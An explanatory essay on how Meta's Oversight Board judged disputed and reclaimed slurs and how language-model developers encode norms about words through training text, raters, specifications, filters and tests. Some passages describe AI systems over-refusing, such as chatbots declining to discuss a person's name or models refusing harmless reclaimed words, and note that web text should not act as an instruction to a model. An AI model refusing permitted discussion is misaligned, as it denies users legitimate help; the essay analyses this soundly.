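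The user's profile picture showed a Black person, so the Board had to consider the exception for self-reference. The majority held that the exception didn't apply, because the user wrote "you" throughout and never claimed to belong to the targeted group. A few members would have applied it, since the post criticised privileged members of that group. Meta does not try to establish a user's race. The organisations it consulted warned against guessing or collecting such data, and the Board agreed that doing so would seriously threaten privacy. Moderators therefore have to recognise a group member's use of a slur from the post alone, although whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable often depends on who is speaking.

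Meta had told the user only that its policy covered things like hateful language, slurs and claims about the coronavirus. The Board recommended that Meta tell people, in their own language, which rule they had broken. Meta had already described software that could do this for English-speaking users, and the Board asked it to confirm that the software was in use and to give a timetable for other languages.

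In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men. The user wrote in the caption that they had been abused with one of the words and wanted to reclaim the words' power. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post in turn. Two left it up or restored it, and three judged it hate speech. Meta finally restored it because an employee happened to notice the removal. Meta could not explain the mistakes because its moderators don't record their reasons.

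The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) decision called Meta's removal of the post a clear error. While the case was open, Meta audited one of the words, an insult for gay men. On 23 February 2022, according to an Oversight Board document, Meta took the word off its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board could not tell whether the audit was routine or whether its own interest had prompted it.

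The Board recommended that Meta explain publicly how it creates, enforces and audits the lists, and that it translate its moderators' instructions into Arabic. Meta published the explanations, which are still the main public account of the process. It refused to translate the instructions, arguing that they change too often for translations to stay reliable.

### "Shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic honorific, and Meta restricted it under a separate policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. Meta removed the word whenever it referred to someone the company had designated as dangerous, because it assumed the word always meant "martyr" and was therefore praise. TASM's *Panels and Abstracts* (2024), from a conference on terrorism and social media, cites Meta's admission that "shaheed" led to more removals under the policy than any other word or phrase. Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs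 in on Meta’s most-moderated word* reports that Meta's internal attempts to rewrite the rule stalled. In February 2023, Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice.

In March 2024 the Board said the ban was too broad and restricted expression disproportionately (MediaNama, 2024). People also use "shaheed" about designated individuals in news reports, academic work and human rights debates, and the word has meanings other than "martyr". The Board wanted Meta to stop presuming that the word broke the rules, and to remove a post only if it also contained signs of violence or broke another rule.

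The monitoring group CyberWell warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that a looser rule could spread pro-terror content, especially as Meta already had gaps in enforcement. The Oversight Board had anticipated part of this objection. According to its *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*, the Board extended its research after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and concluded that its advice held up during the war in Gaza. CyberWell's concern about enforcement remains reasonable, because moderators now have to read the surrounding text, which takes more skill than spotting a word.

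Meta dropped the blanket ban, but SMEX, an Arab digital-rights group, found Meta's response vague and complained that the company refuses to publish its lists of banned terms.

### A Polish word and a Kenyan one

In April 2025 the Board ruled on a meme in which Confederation, a far-right Polish political alliance, called a Black migrant a "murzyn". Many Poles consider this word for a Black person derogatory, while others say it is neutral. Meta had considered adding the word to its slur list in 2023 but decided against it, partly because of the word's neutral history and partly because a ban might also catch similar words.

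*Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) shows that a majority of the Oversight Board judged a Polish word on much the same evidence as a dictionary editor would. Online, the word appeared overwhelmingly in derogatory statements about Black people. The main Polish dictionaries had updated their definitions to recognise it as offensive, and in 2020 the Polish Language Council had advised against using it in public. The majority found it especially compelling that the people the word names regard it as derogatory and harmful. A minority replied that a word should not be banned just because it is offensive, and wanted evidence that its use had been, and still was, intrinsic to discrimination and violence. The minority was right that a dictionary label is not enough to justify a ban, but the majority also had evidence of how the word was used and how the people it names regard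 it.

The ruling obliged Meta to remove the meme. The Board also recommended adding the word to the Polish list, but Meta did not. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta instead classed the word as a "proxy term", meaning that an attack on people under that name counts as an attack on the group. The word alone is therefore still allowed. The majority had said that the meme would have been permissible without the slur, so a new meme of the same kind would probably stay up.

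Meta accepted a recommendation to consult affected groups when it audits its slur lists. By the end of 2025, it had asked outside partners in high-risk countries for suggestions but had not finished the audit.

The Kenyan case concerned a word that Meta had listed and that then changed. "Tugeges" comes from a Kikuyu verb for staring in puzzlement.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The word spreads during the general election as a name for Kikuyu voters who supposedly vote without thinking |
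| September 2023 | Kenya's cohesion commission says it has no plans to ban the word |
| January 2024 | Meta lists it as an insult to the Kikuyu |
| June 2024 | The commission calls it hurtful and dehumanising, but doesn't class it as hate speech |
| February 2025 | Meta's software removes a Facebook comment that applies it to a politician's supporters |
| June 2025 | The Board questions the listing |
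| July 2025 | Meta delists the word and restores the comment |
| December 2025 | The Board rules that the removal was wrong |

By 2025 many Kenyans were applying a word on Meta's slur lists to anyone who voted out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnicity. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board concluded that the word should not have counted as a slur when the user posted the comment, and arguably not in January 2024 either. Meta told the Board that the frequency of its audits depends on resources. The 2025 audit of the Swahili lists began in July, after Meta had removed the word.

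The Board did not object to Meta's caution in Kenya, where violence after an earlier election killed 1,200 people. But it recommended the milder step of warning people about a post so that they can reword it. When Meta tried such warnings over 12 weeks in 2023, users deleted their own posts more than 20 percent of the time. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) declared the recommendation fully implemented, citing mainly a short course that erases a user's first penalty. Users take the course after their post is removed, so it is not much of a substitute for a warning. Neither a warning nor the course would have helped the Kenyan commenter much, because the mistake was in the slur list.

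### Rulings in 2026

Meta has kept removing reclaimed words. In April 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an Instagram post honouring older lesbian couples in Brazil, which Meta had removed because it contained a reclaimed word for lesbians (Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026)). In June the Board decided five similar cases together in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). A Greek drag performer and a Turkish speaker in Berlin had each used a slur for gay men about themselves. An Ecuadorian had greeted a friend as "cholo", which can be an insult to Indigenous and mixed-race people or a term of affection. A white American rapper had responded to a Black rapper's verse and replaced its racial slur with an insult for white people. A Hindi video had told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste name that others have used as an insult.

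Meta restored all five posts, only one of which was in English, after the Board asked about them. These cases can't show how often Meta makes this mistake, because the Board chose them from appeals. Meta could show this by publishing its accuracy audits, as the Board recommended in 2024, but it had not done so by June 2026. In May, 73 of the Board's recommendations were still in progress.

Other abuse contains no listed word. In February 2026 the Oversight Board decided two cases about emojis used against Black people, covered in Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*. The newest case, announced in the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), is about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. Meta disabled the account and then referred its own decision to the Board,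 because Meta finds intent hard to judge from a profile.

### The January 2025 rewrite

On 7 January 2025 Meta revised its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". It kept the rule against slurs but changed some of the rules around it. Meta now explains that people sometimes use insulting language when discussing politics or religion, and that its policies leave room for this. It also moved accusations of less serious crimes to a part of the policy that doesn't protect migrants, so users may now write that most migrants are thieves. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* (2026) reports new allowances for discussion of "transgenderism" and homosexuality.

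For listed words, the change in enforcement probably mattered more. Meta now treats breaches of this policy as less severe and relies more on user reports and less on software to find them, except in countries in crisis. Kenya was also an exception because of its upcoming election. If nobody in a group objects to a slur, nobody may report it, and the post is more likely to stay up than before.

Meta justifies the rewrite by saying that its rules should restrict less political speech and its systems should make fewer mistakes. The wrongful removals the Board has documented support the second point. Some critics think Meta still removes too much. The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) called several of the Board's April 2025 rulings censorship. But relying less on software won't fix the errors over reclaimed words if human moderators make them too. Three Arabic speakers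 misjudged the 2021 post, and users wrote the five posts in the June 2026 decision after the rewrite.

The Board mainly criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without its usual process, and for publishing no assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered safeguards such as user reports. The Board also pointed out that people who report a post may never learn that nobody reviewed it, which matters more now that Meta depends on reports.

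The Board asked Meta to make the policy neutral by removing the word "transgenderism", which The Advocate calls an anti-trans term. According to The Advocate, Meta was still "assessing feasibility" in March 2026.

### Lists and dictionaries compared

Users can't look up Meta's lists and complain about an entry, as Native American readers did about a dictionary's label for "redskin". In the South African case, a minority of the Board wanted Meta to publish the lists. The majority first wanted to know more about the risks, including whether people would use the lists to evade the rules. Evasion is a real risk, but secrecy can also delay objections. A Kenyan coalition of media, academic, government and technology representatives explained the wider use of "tugeges" to the Board in 2025. The coalition's members could have objected in 2024 if the list had been public.

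Mistakes on a platform's list also do more harm than mistakes in a dictionary. Readers can ignore a doubtful dictionary label, but when a word is wrongly listed, software can delete ordinary posts and penalise the people who wrote them. Leaving a real slur off the list is harmful too, because the people it targets keep seeing it. A dictionary editor can reasonably label a word "sometimes offensive" on evidence too thin for a ban, and revise the label later.

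Meta lists a slur by market and leaves moderators to recognise the word's other meanings, whereas dictionary editors label each sense. Listing by market partly solves the problem of words that are slurs in only some places. The severe South African slur, for example, is spelled almost the same as a word that Muslims in India use for non-believers, and the Oversight Board had earlier restored an Indian post containing the Indian word. But when the Board asked whether listing a word in one market bans it everywhere, Meta first answered that its prohibition on slurs was global, and then that a listing applied only in its own market. The Board still couldn't tell how this worked in practice.

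Old editions of a dictionary show when a label was added, even if nobody recorded why. Meta must keep some dates for its lists, because it gave them to the Oversight Board, but it doesn't publish the lists' history. A user whose old post is removed cannot check whether the word was on the list when they wrote it, and Meta applies its current rules to old posts. The public rules can also be out of date. Meta updated its policy in December 2023 and enforced the new version worldwide for many months while publishing it only in American English. Users elsewhere saw an outdated translation by default until the Board asked about it.

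## Where a language model's norms about words are kept

Meta knows the day it took "tugeges" off its slur list, but the developer of a language model has no single entry to date or delete. How a chatbot treats the word depends on the text it learned from, people's ratings of its answers, the developer's written rules, the filters around the model and the instructions that open each conversation. A developer can change some of these within an hour, but others only by training the model again.

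### Text seen in training

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and news. Each time a word occurs, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the word becomes associated with the sentences it appears in. The model learns that a word is an insult without anyone entering a definition or label, both from insulting sentences and from dictionary entries, style guides and arguments that discuss the word. The discussions are probably better evidence than the insulting sentences.

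A model's training text determines how it understands a word when nobody tells it otherwise, and that text contains more examples of old usage than new. If a collection has 20,000 examples of a word from before its standing changed and 1,000 from after, fewer than 5 percent show the new use. If the next model's collection adds 3,000 recent examples, the share rises to about 17 percent. A model doesn't simply average its examples, and can learn to tell the two senses of "gammon" apart from context. But it needs enough recent examples to do so, and the last months before a training cutoff are thinly covered because people go on writing about any period for years afterwards.

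Developers also filter the text, sometimes with word lists. Google's researchers built C4, a widely used collection of web text, by discarding every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and found that this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Such a filter discards pages that use a word as an insult, pages that reclaim it and pages that explain why it hurts, so the model has less evidence about the words for which these norms matter most.

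To change this layer, a developer has to train a new model or continue training an old one on newer text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several new models for ChatGPT in the first half of 2026 alone, though a new name doesn't guarantee newer training text. Old models also stay in use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change at that time to its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. A company using GPT-4o's first version, which was trained on text up to October 2023, could still have been using norms more than two years old. If that version learned "tugeges" at all, it would have learned the use from the 2022 election, not the wider one that Kenyans described in 2025.

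### Raters and their instructions

A language model trained only to predict text will continue an insult as readily as any other text, so developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. When a user asks about a slur, people's comparisons largely determine whether the model explains the word, warns about it or declines to answer.

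Raters work from written instructions. OpenAI intended its first *Model Spec* (2024), a public statement of how its models should behave, partly as guidelines for the people who label its training data. But if raters are told to prefer the answer without slurs, each rater still has to decide which words are slurs. Two Polish raters might follow this instruction and choose different answers if one grew up with "murzyn" as a neutral word and the other has been called it.

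A new instruction affects only new ratings, unless the developer discards the old ones or pays people to repeat them. A comparison often records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so a developer who returns to it years later may be unable to tell the reason. Merriam-Webster's editors had the same problem when they found no note explaining the 1961 label on "redskin".

*SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles. A model, rather than a human rater, compares answers against the principles. Anthropic can change a principle by editing a sentence, but the model that compares the answers learned which words count as offensive from its own training text, and may pass those judgments on to its successor.

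Developers can also correct raters' judgments by surveying the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. A general survey is good for testing broad principles, but it will rarely settle whether a word is offensive, because it may reach few members of the group the word names. If that group makes up 1 percent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of its members.

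### What OpenAI forbids and what a user can permit

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. A user or developer can override a user-level default by explicitly asking for something else, and can override a guideline by implication alone. OpenAI's example of a guideline is the one against swearing, which no longer applies when someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

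OpenAI's rule on hateful content is a root rule. The model must not generate hateful content targeting protected groups, which OpenAI lists as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." The ban covers "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". The model may still refer to or depict hateful content from an objective point of view, in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as it doesn't endorse the content.

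Ordinary abuse falls under a separate, user-level rule. The model should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals unless someone explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. In OpenAI's example, the model should roast a short, balding computer science professor who asks for it. Two requests for a roommate advertisement show the boundary between the rules. The model should include "no parents" but leave out "no white people".

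| How the model classes the language | Level of the rule | Who can permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Guideline | A user or developer, even by implication |
| Insult unrelated to a protected group | User | A user or developer who explicitly asks |
| Slur or insult against a protected group | Root | Nobody, apart from the exceptions for discussing or transforming hateful content |

Reclassifying a word therefore changes who may permit it. If "tugeges" insults the Kikuyu, the root rule applies, and a model should refuse a Kenyan satirist who asks for a sketch in which one politician uses it against another's supporters, unless the sketch qualifies as critical depiction. If it insults anyone who votes out of blind loyalty, the user-level rule applies, and the satirist can have the sketch by asking. The word can move from one rule to the other without any change to the Model Spec's text.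 "Gammon" would move from the user-level rule to the root rule if a model came to treat it as an insult for white people rather than for a kind of voter.

OpenAI's published rule doesn't list any words. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version may not include every detail, so internal policies may name some. The published rule leaves the decision about a word to the model. The four examples below it concern taunting a gay schoolmate, arguing for putting Christians in camps, the roommate advertisement and a criticism of "conversion therapy". They don't help much with disputed words, because none of the answers depends on whether a particular word is a slur.

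OpenAI's rule fits reclaimed words badly. Unlike Meta's, it has no exceptions for self-reference and positive use, and a drag performer who wants a slur for gay men in a stage biography isn't asking for an objective or educational discussion. A proud use of the word arguably doesn't "target" anybody, so it seems sensible to read the rule as not applying. But the sentence that follows includes slurs in the ban without qualification, so a cautious model could reasonably refuse.

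Another root rule helps if the performer has already written the biography. The model should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or correct text the user supplies, even when the result would otherwise be forbidden as sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that repeating what the user already has adds little harm, and that people need such help for work like content moderation. The model must not add new forbidden material, which is hard to avoid in translation because the model has to decide how strong an insult is in both languages. Translating "murzyn" as a severe English slur may add an insult the writer did not intend, while choosing a neutral word may remove an intended one.

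The authority levels also affect who can correct a model that is wrong about a word. Under the 2025 text, the model should not let lower-authority instructions influence how it interprets higher-authority rules, so that people can't argue their way around the rules. But a user who truthfully explains that Kenyans now use "tugeges" for voters of any ethnicity is also trying to influence how the model interprets the rule on slurs. If the model ignores all such claims, its norms stay outdated, but if it accepts them all, users can easily mislead it. The model should probably treat the user's claim as evidence to check, which is easier if it can search the web.

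### A text written ahead of the models

OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it usually writes the Spec about zero to three months ahead of its models' present behaviour. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose changes, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Changes usually follow public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies or new products. A complaint that the rule on slurs is unclear could therefore lead to a revision, but a change in how offensive a word is would not obviously prompt one, because it would not make any sentence in the Spec false.

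Training may lag behind the text. OpenAI also warns that training can teach behaviour the company did not intend, cannot cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model makes mistakes in new cases. For instance, a model might learn to refuse a word because it appeared in refused examples, and go on refusing it when its sense is harmless. The three months refer only to how far ahead the writers look, and a model's understanding of a word can be older than that.

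The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec appeared in May 2024, and the next is dated 12 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Others followed in April, September, October and December 2025, and in August and October 2026. OpenAI has therefore published at least eight versions in about two and a half years, at intervals of six weeks to nine months and about every four months on average. Readers have to check for new versions themselves, because OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer publish a blog post for every update.

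OpenAI's summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 versions mention no change to the rule on hateful content, although both refer to small edits that they don't list. The version of 29 October 2026 changed more. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents guidance reorganised around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with the Model Spec still the only source of root rules. However, OpenAI moved a rule about an agent's side effects from root level to user level, so a revision can also change who may permit something without changing the meaning of any word.

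According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October version of the Model Spec adds a default on following relevant social norms, which OpenAI counts as part of care. This suits a changing language better than a fixed list of polite terms would. But it depends heavily on the model knowing current norms, and the model learned most of what it knows about norms before its training cutoff. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still says its production models don't fully reflect the Model Spec.

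### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 that leaves more to the model's judgement. Its few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, cover matters such as biological weapons and sexual material involving children, but not slurs. Claude should weigh the likely harm of an answer against its value, considering the context and the people affected. Users can ask for crude language, but a company that builds on Claude cannot direct it to demean the company's users against their wishes. More generally, Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 Model Spec widened the difference.

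Anthropic's approach has an advantage for reclaimed or disputed words, because the model can consider who is speaking and why without first classifying the word. The drag performer's biography, for example, is easier to handle when no rule bans slurs outright. But outsiders can't tell in advance what the model will do. OpenAI defends written rules partly for this reason, arguing that people need a text they can debate and hold the company to. OpenAI's own standard is that two readers should be able to agree on whether a typical answer breaks a rule. Its rule on hateful content probably meets that standard for the most severe slurs but not for words like "murzyn".

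Both approaches still depend on training text. Anthropic also wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones when it discusses contested subjects. The neutral alternative to a disputed word like "Terf" may change within a few years. A model told to choose the neutral term will choose the one that was neutral in the text it learned from.

### Filters around the model

Many chatbots also use software outside the model to check users' messages, the model's answers or both. A blocklist looks for particular strings of letters. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as hateful and not hateful. Either can stop a request before it reaches the model. The chatbots' refusals to discuss Kike Hernandez seem to have come from such a filter, though the companies did not confirm this.

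An engineer can edit a blocklist in minutes, but it may still be the most neglected part of the system, because nobody has to open it while it appears to work. Changing a classifier takes longer, since the developer needs new labelled examples and has to retrain and retest it. Until then, its results reflect the judgements of the people who labelled the old examples.

Classifiers also influence which models reach the public. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had flagged more content. This is a sensible safeguard against a model that has become worse, but if the monitoring software has outdated norms, a model that correctly starts using a reclaimed name will also produce more flags and may look worse than its predecessor.

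Systems that stack filters tend to pick up new prohibitions quickly and keep old ones for a long time. Suppose a word must get past a blocklist, a classifier and the model itself, and the developer updates these after one, six and twelve months respectively. If the word has become offensive, the updated blocklist can stop it after one month. If it has stopped being offensive, the model can discuss it freely only after twelve months, when all three have been updated. The quick prohibition is also crude, since a blocklist can only withhold a sentence, not choose a better word.

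### System prompts and policies read at run time

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, and the model reads it afresh each time. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational by default. A developer could likewise add a sentence about a word, and the change would take effect in the next conversation. But the sentence would take up space in every conversation, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do with the word, so this method works for a few urgent cases but is poorly suited to a long list of words. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a company that builds on its models can use its own prompt to lift the default against abuse but not to permit slurs.

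The same idea can work for filters. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of text, and return a judgement with their reasoning. An ordinary classifier learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples, but a moderator using gpt-oss-safeguard can rewrite the policy's paragraph on "tugeges" and apply it the same day. OpenAI recommends this approach when harms are new or changing, and when there are too few examples to train a classifier.

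Its accuracy is modest by the strictest measure OpenAI reported, which counted an item as correct only if the model, given several policies at once, judged it correctly under all of them. The larger model did this for about 46 percent of items, compared with about 35 percent for the general model it was built from. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than this score. If each item came with five policies, a model with an independent 86 percent chance of being right on each would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. Even so, 14 errors in every 100 judgements would be too many for software that deletes posts without human review.

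OpenAI also reported that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. A company can save time and money by using a small, fast classifier to select the messages that need a closer look. This partly brings back the old problem, because the small classifier will not select an insult it has never learned.

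A policy that the model reads at run time keeps its norms current only if the policy contains the new information. The rule "Remove slurs" relies on the model's old knowledge of which words are slurs, whether the model reads the rule at run time or learned it in training. The rule "Treat 'tugeges' as an insult to the Kikuyu only when the writer means their ethnicity" gives the model information it may not have had. How quickly this method works therefore depends on how soon somebody notices a change in usage and writes it into the policy.

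### Looking a word up

A model with a search tool can look up some of that information. It would search for the word, read dictionary entries and recent articles, and compare their dates and places with the user's situation before answering. For "Terf", it would find the OED's note and could pass on the warning even if its training text was older than the entry.

Looking up a word works only if the model suspects it needs to. A model that has learned a word as harmless has little reason to check before using it, and one that has learned it as a slur may refuse before searching. Dictionaries can also be decades behind, and search results are easy to distort, since a campaign that fills an editor's inbox can also fill web pages. OpenAI's authority levels limit the damage by giving text from tools no authority by default. The model should therefore not treat a web page's claim that a slur is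 now acceptable as an instruction to use it, though it may still treat the page as evidence about usage.

According to KIberblick, the October 2026 version has a new section on context, under which the model should similarly weigh the usefulness of stored memories, files and tool results against risks such as being out of date, being misread or suiting a different audience. The same risks would be worth considering for what the model learned in training, which is often older than anything it retrieves.

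### Test sets used before release

The tests developers run before releasing a model also contain norms. Alongside its March 2026 account, OpenAI released an evaluation that tries to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. That suits its purpose of showing broad gaps between the text and the models' behaviour, but it is unlikely to reveal a problem with one word. If 5 of 1,000 sensitive words have changed in standing since the last model, a test of 20 words chosen at random from the 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the five.

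A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a test in which automated software repeatedly prompted a model from the company Essential AI to complete a partial slur. The test's name indicates that its words are reclaimed slurs. The model passed all 256 attempts. This is reassuring if the concern is a model that produces insults, but a model that can never complete the name of a group's own magazine or march would get the same perfect score. This was an outside test, and there is no evidence that Essential AI used it to decide on a release.

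Many tests use a second model to judge the answers, as *SpecEval* does when it checks whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. If both models learned from similar text, they may both reflect outdated usage of a word, and the judge will approve the mistake. People who write test answers by hand can make the same mistake, but they can record when they wrote each answer. The reverse problem, judging an older model by newer norms, is easier to see. OpenAI says that a small part of the apparent improvement in its models over time comes from measuring older models against more recent policies.

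### Which parts keep an old norm longest

The table orders these parts roughly by how long an outdated norm can remain in each after a developer decides to change it. The times for the Model Spec come from its published versions, and the others are estimates.

| Part | What a change requires | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Text seen in training | A new or further trained model | Several months to more than two years |
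| Raters' judgements | New instructions, new ratings and more training | Months |
| Model specification | Approval of new text, then training to match | About four months between versions, plus training |
| Classifier | New labelled examples, training and testing | Weeks to months |
| Test set | New questions and reference answers | Days, if someone reviews it |
| Blocklist | An edit | Minutes, if someone reviews it |
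| System prompt or run-time policy | An edit | Minutes to days |

The order would be different if it were based on how long a norm lasts when nobody decides to change it. Developers eventually replace old training text to give new models more recent knowledge, even if nobody thinks about a particular word. Blocklists and test sets are not renewed automatically, and a company may carry them from one model to the next, so a forgotten blocklist entry could outlast several generations of models.

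The training text matters most for a rule like OpenAI's, because it supplies the meaning of "slur". The company can keep the rule unchanged for years, but the model applies it to the words that were treated as slurs in its training text. If a developer in 1965 had trained a model on American newspapers and told it to use respectful names for Black Americans, the model would have written "Negro", and ten years later it would still have used that word to follow the instruction. A firmer instruction would not have helped unless it told the model that the respectful name was now "Black".

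## Tests of models on words whose meaning has changed

Nobody can test a chatbot from 1965, but researchers can train a classifier on one period's posts and try it on later ones. Florio, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Time of your hate*, did this with Italian tweets and found that their language model was highly sensitive to the gap in time between its training posts and the test posts. Researchers usually measure such losses with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

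F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) report in *No Time Like the Present* that the F1 scores of the two Italian classifiers fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months of test tweets. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

A fall like this doesn't show that any word became more or less offensive. Justen and colleagues tested classifiers using 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Classifiers trained on comments from before the coronavirus pandemic did much worse on comments written during it, when most of the new vocabulary concerned the pandemic. This could have happened even if the newspaper's moderators judged insults the same way throughout.

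An overall score also combines three kinds of mistakes. A model can miss a new slur, flag a word that is no longer offensive or that the speaker uses harmlessly, or judge an old text by present-day reactions. Correcting one of these can easily make another worse.

### Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, along with OpenAI's moderation software and Google's Perspective, a scoring service that has itself changed over the years. Their first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singapore collection, which people had labelled as hateful or not. Most of the models had to label each post "respectful" or "toxic", and the team scored the results for each year separately.

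GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its score on harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts, and many got better on harmless ones. The team blames outdated associations, as it does for "gammon".

A simpler explanation for most of the fall is that the mix of posts changed. FLAN-T5-small scored zero on hateful posts in every year, so it evidently called practically everything harmless. Such a model finds all the harmless posts, and its precision on them equals their share of the sample, p, so its F1 score on harmless posts is 2p ÷ (1 + p). FLAN-T5-small's score of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 therefore implies that the harmless share rose from about 50 percent to 71 percent. When hateful posts are a smaller share of the sample, the same rate of false alarms on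 harmless posts lowers precision on hateful posts more, which lowers the F1 score on them.

Combining these shares with GPT-4o's two scores for each year gives its underlying error rates.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are hateful | about 50% | about 29% |
| GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Hateful posts that GPT-4o caught | about 80% | about 80% |
| Harmless posts that GPT-4o flagged | about 30% | about 36% |

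GPT-4o detected the same proportion of hateful posts at the end as at the beginning. Even if its false alarms had not increased, its score would have fallen to about 0.64. mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues give as an example of a declining model, detected a little under half of the hateful posts in both years. The corpus of newspapers and forums can mislead in the same way.

The experiment is also a weak test of outdated knowledge, because GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, could have learned from every year in the test. A proper test would use posts written after a model's cutoff. Some of GPT-4o's false alarms may only reflect the wording of the question, since a post can be toxic without being hateful. GPT-4o is old, so its scores are a poor guide to how a model released in 2026 would do.

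### Missing new words

The second experiment comes closer to the problem of new slurs. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a recent coinage in place of a familiar expression with the same meaning. Some coinages were new combinations, such as "doomscrolling", some were new terms for new things, such as "long covid", and some were old words with new senses, such as "ice" for cars that run on petrol or diesel. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not, with substantial agreement (kappa 0.67). A model that interprets the new word correctly should classify both sentences in a pair the same way.

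Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10 percent of the pairs. GPT-3.5 did so on 15 percent and GPT-4o on 9 percent, or about 32 pairs. Perspective changed its verdict on only 3 percent and was the most accurate. Four models never changed their verdict, because three gave every sentence the same label and DeepSeek's small model almost never gave a usable answer.

These rates are high enough to matter for a moderation system, since the changed word should have made no difference. But none of the examples the team gives is a slur, and old words with new senses, the type most like "gammon", caused slightly fewer changes than the other two types. The experiment also lacks a control in which one familiar synonym replaces another. If a model's output changes on 8 percent of those pairs too, the model is unstable in general, and new words have little to do with the result.

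*Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech Using a Weakly Supervised Two-path Bootstrapping* (Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang, 2017) describes a system that finds new slurs automatically. It starts with 20 known slurs and treats every tweet that contains one as hateful. If another word is at least 100 times as frequent in those tweets as in tweets generally, the system adds it to the list and searches again. A small neural network learns from the same tweets to recognise hatred expressed without slurs. On 62 million tweets from around the 2016 American election, the combined system found about four times as many hateful tweets as a classifier trained on hand-labelled tweets.

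The method can pick up a new insult within days, but it depends on the starting list, and Gao and colleagues made questionable choices about what to include. They removed "gypsy" because people now mostly used it for a fashionable bohemian lifestyle. They went by majority usage, and the Roma people whom the word names might well have decided differently. They kept "Islamist", which newspapers use for a political movement, and "Negro", which also occurs in the names of old institutions and in quotations. The method counted every tweet containing these words as hateful, which could teach the software to treat more harmless words as slurs.

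### Whether standard tests reveal the problem

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether the models that do well on four standard tests, whose examples are fixed, do well over time. They compared the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The eight correlations were between −0.31 and 0.19, and the researchers concluded that the standard tests are an unreliable guide to how models do over time.

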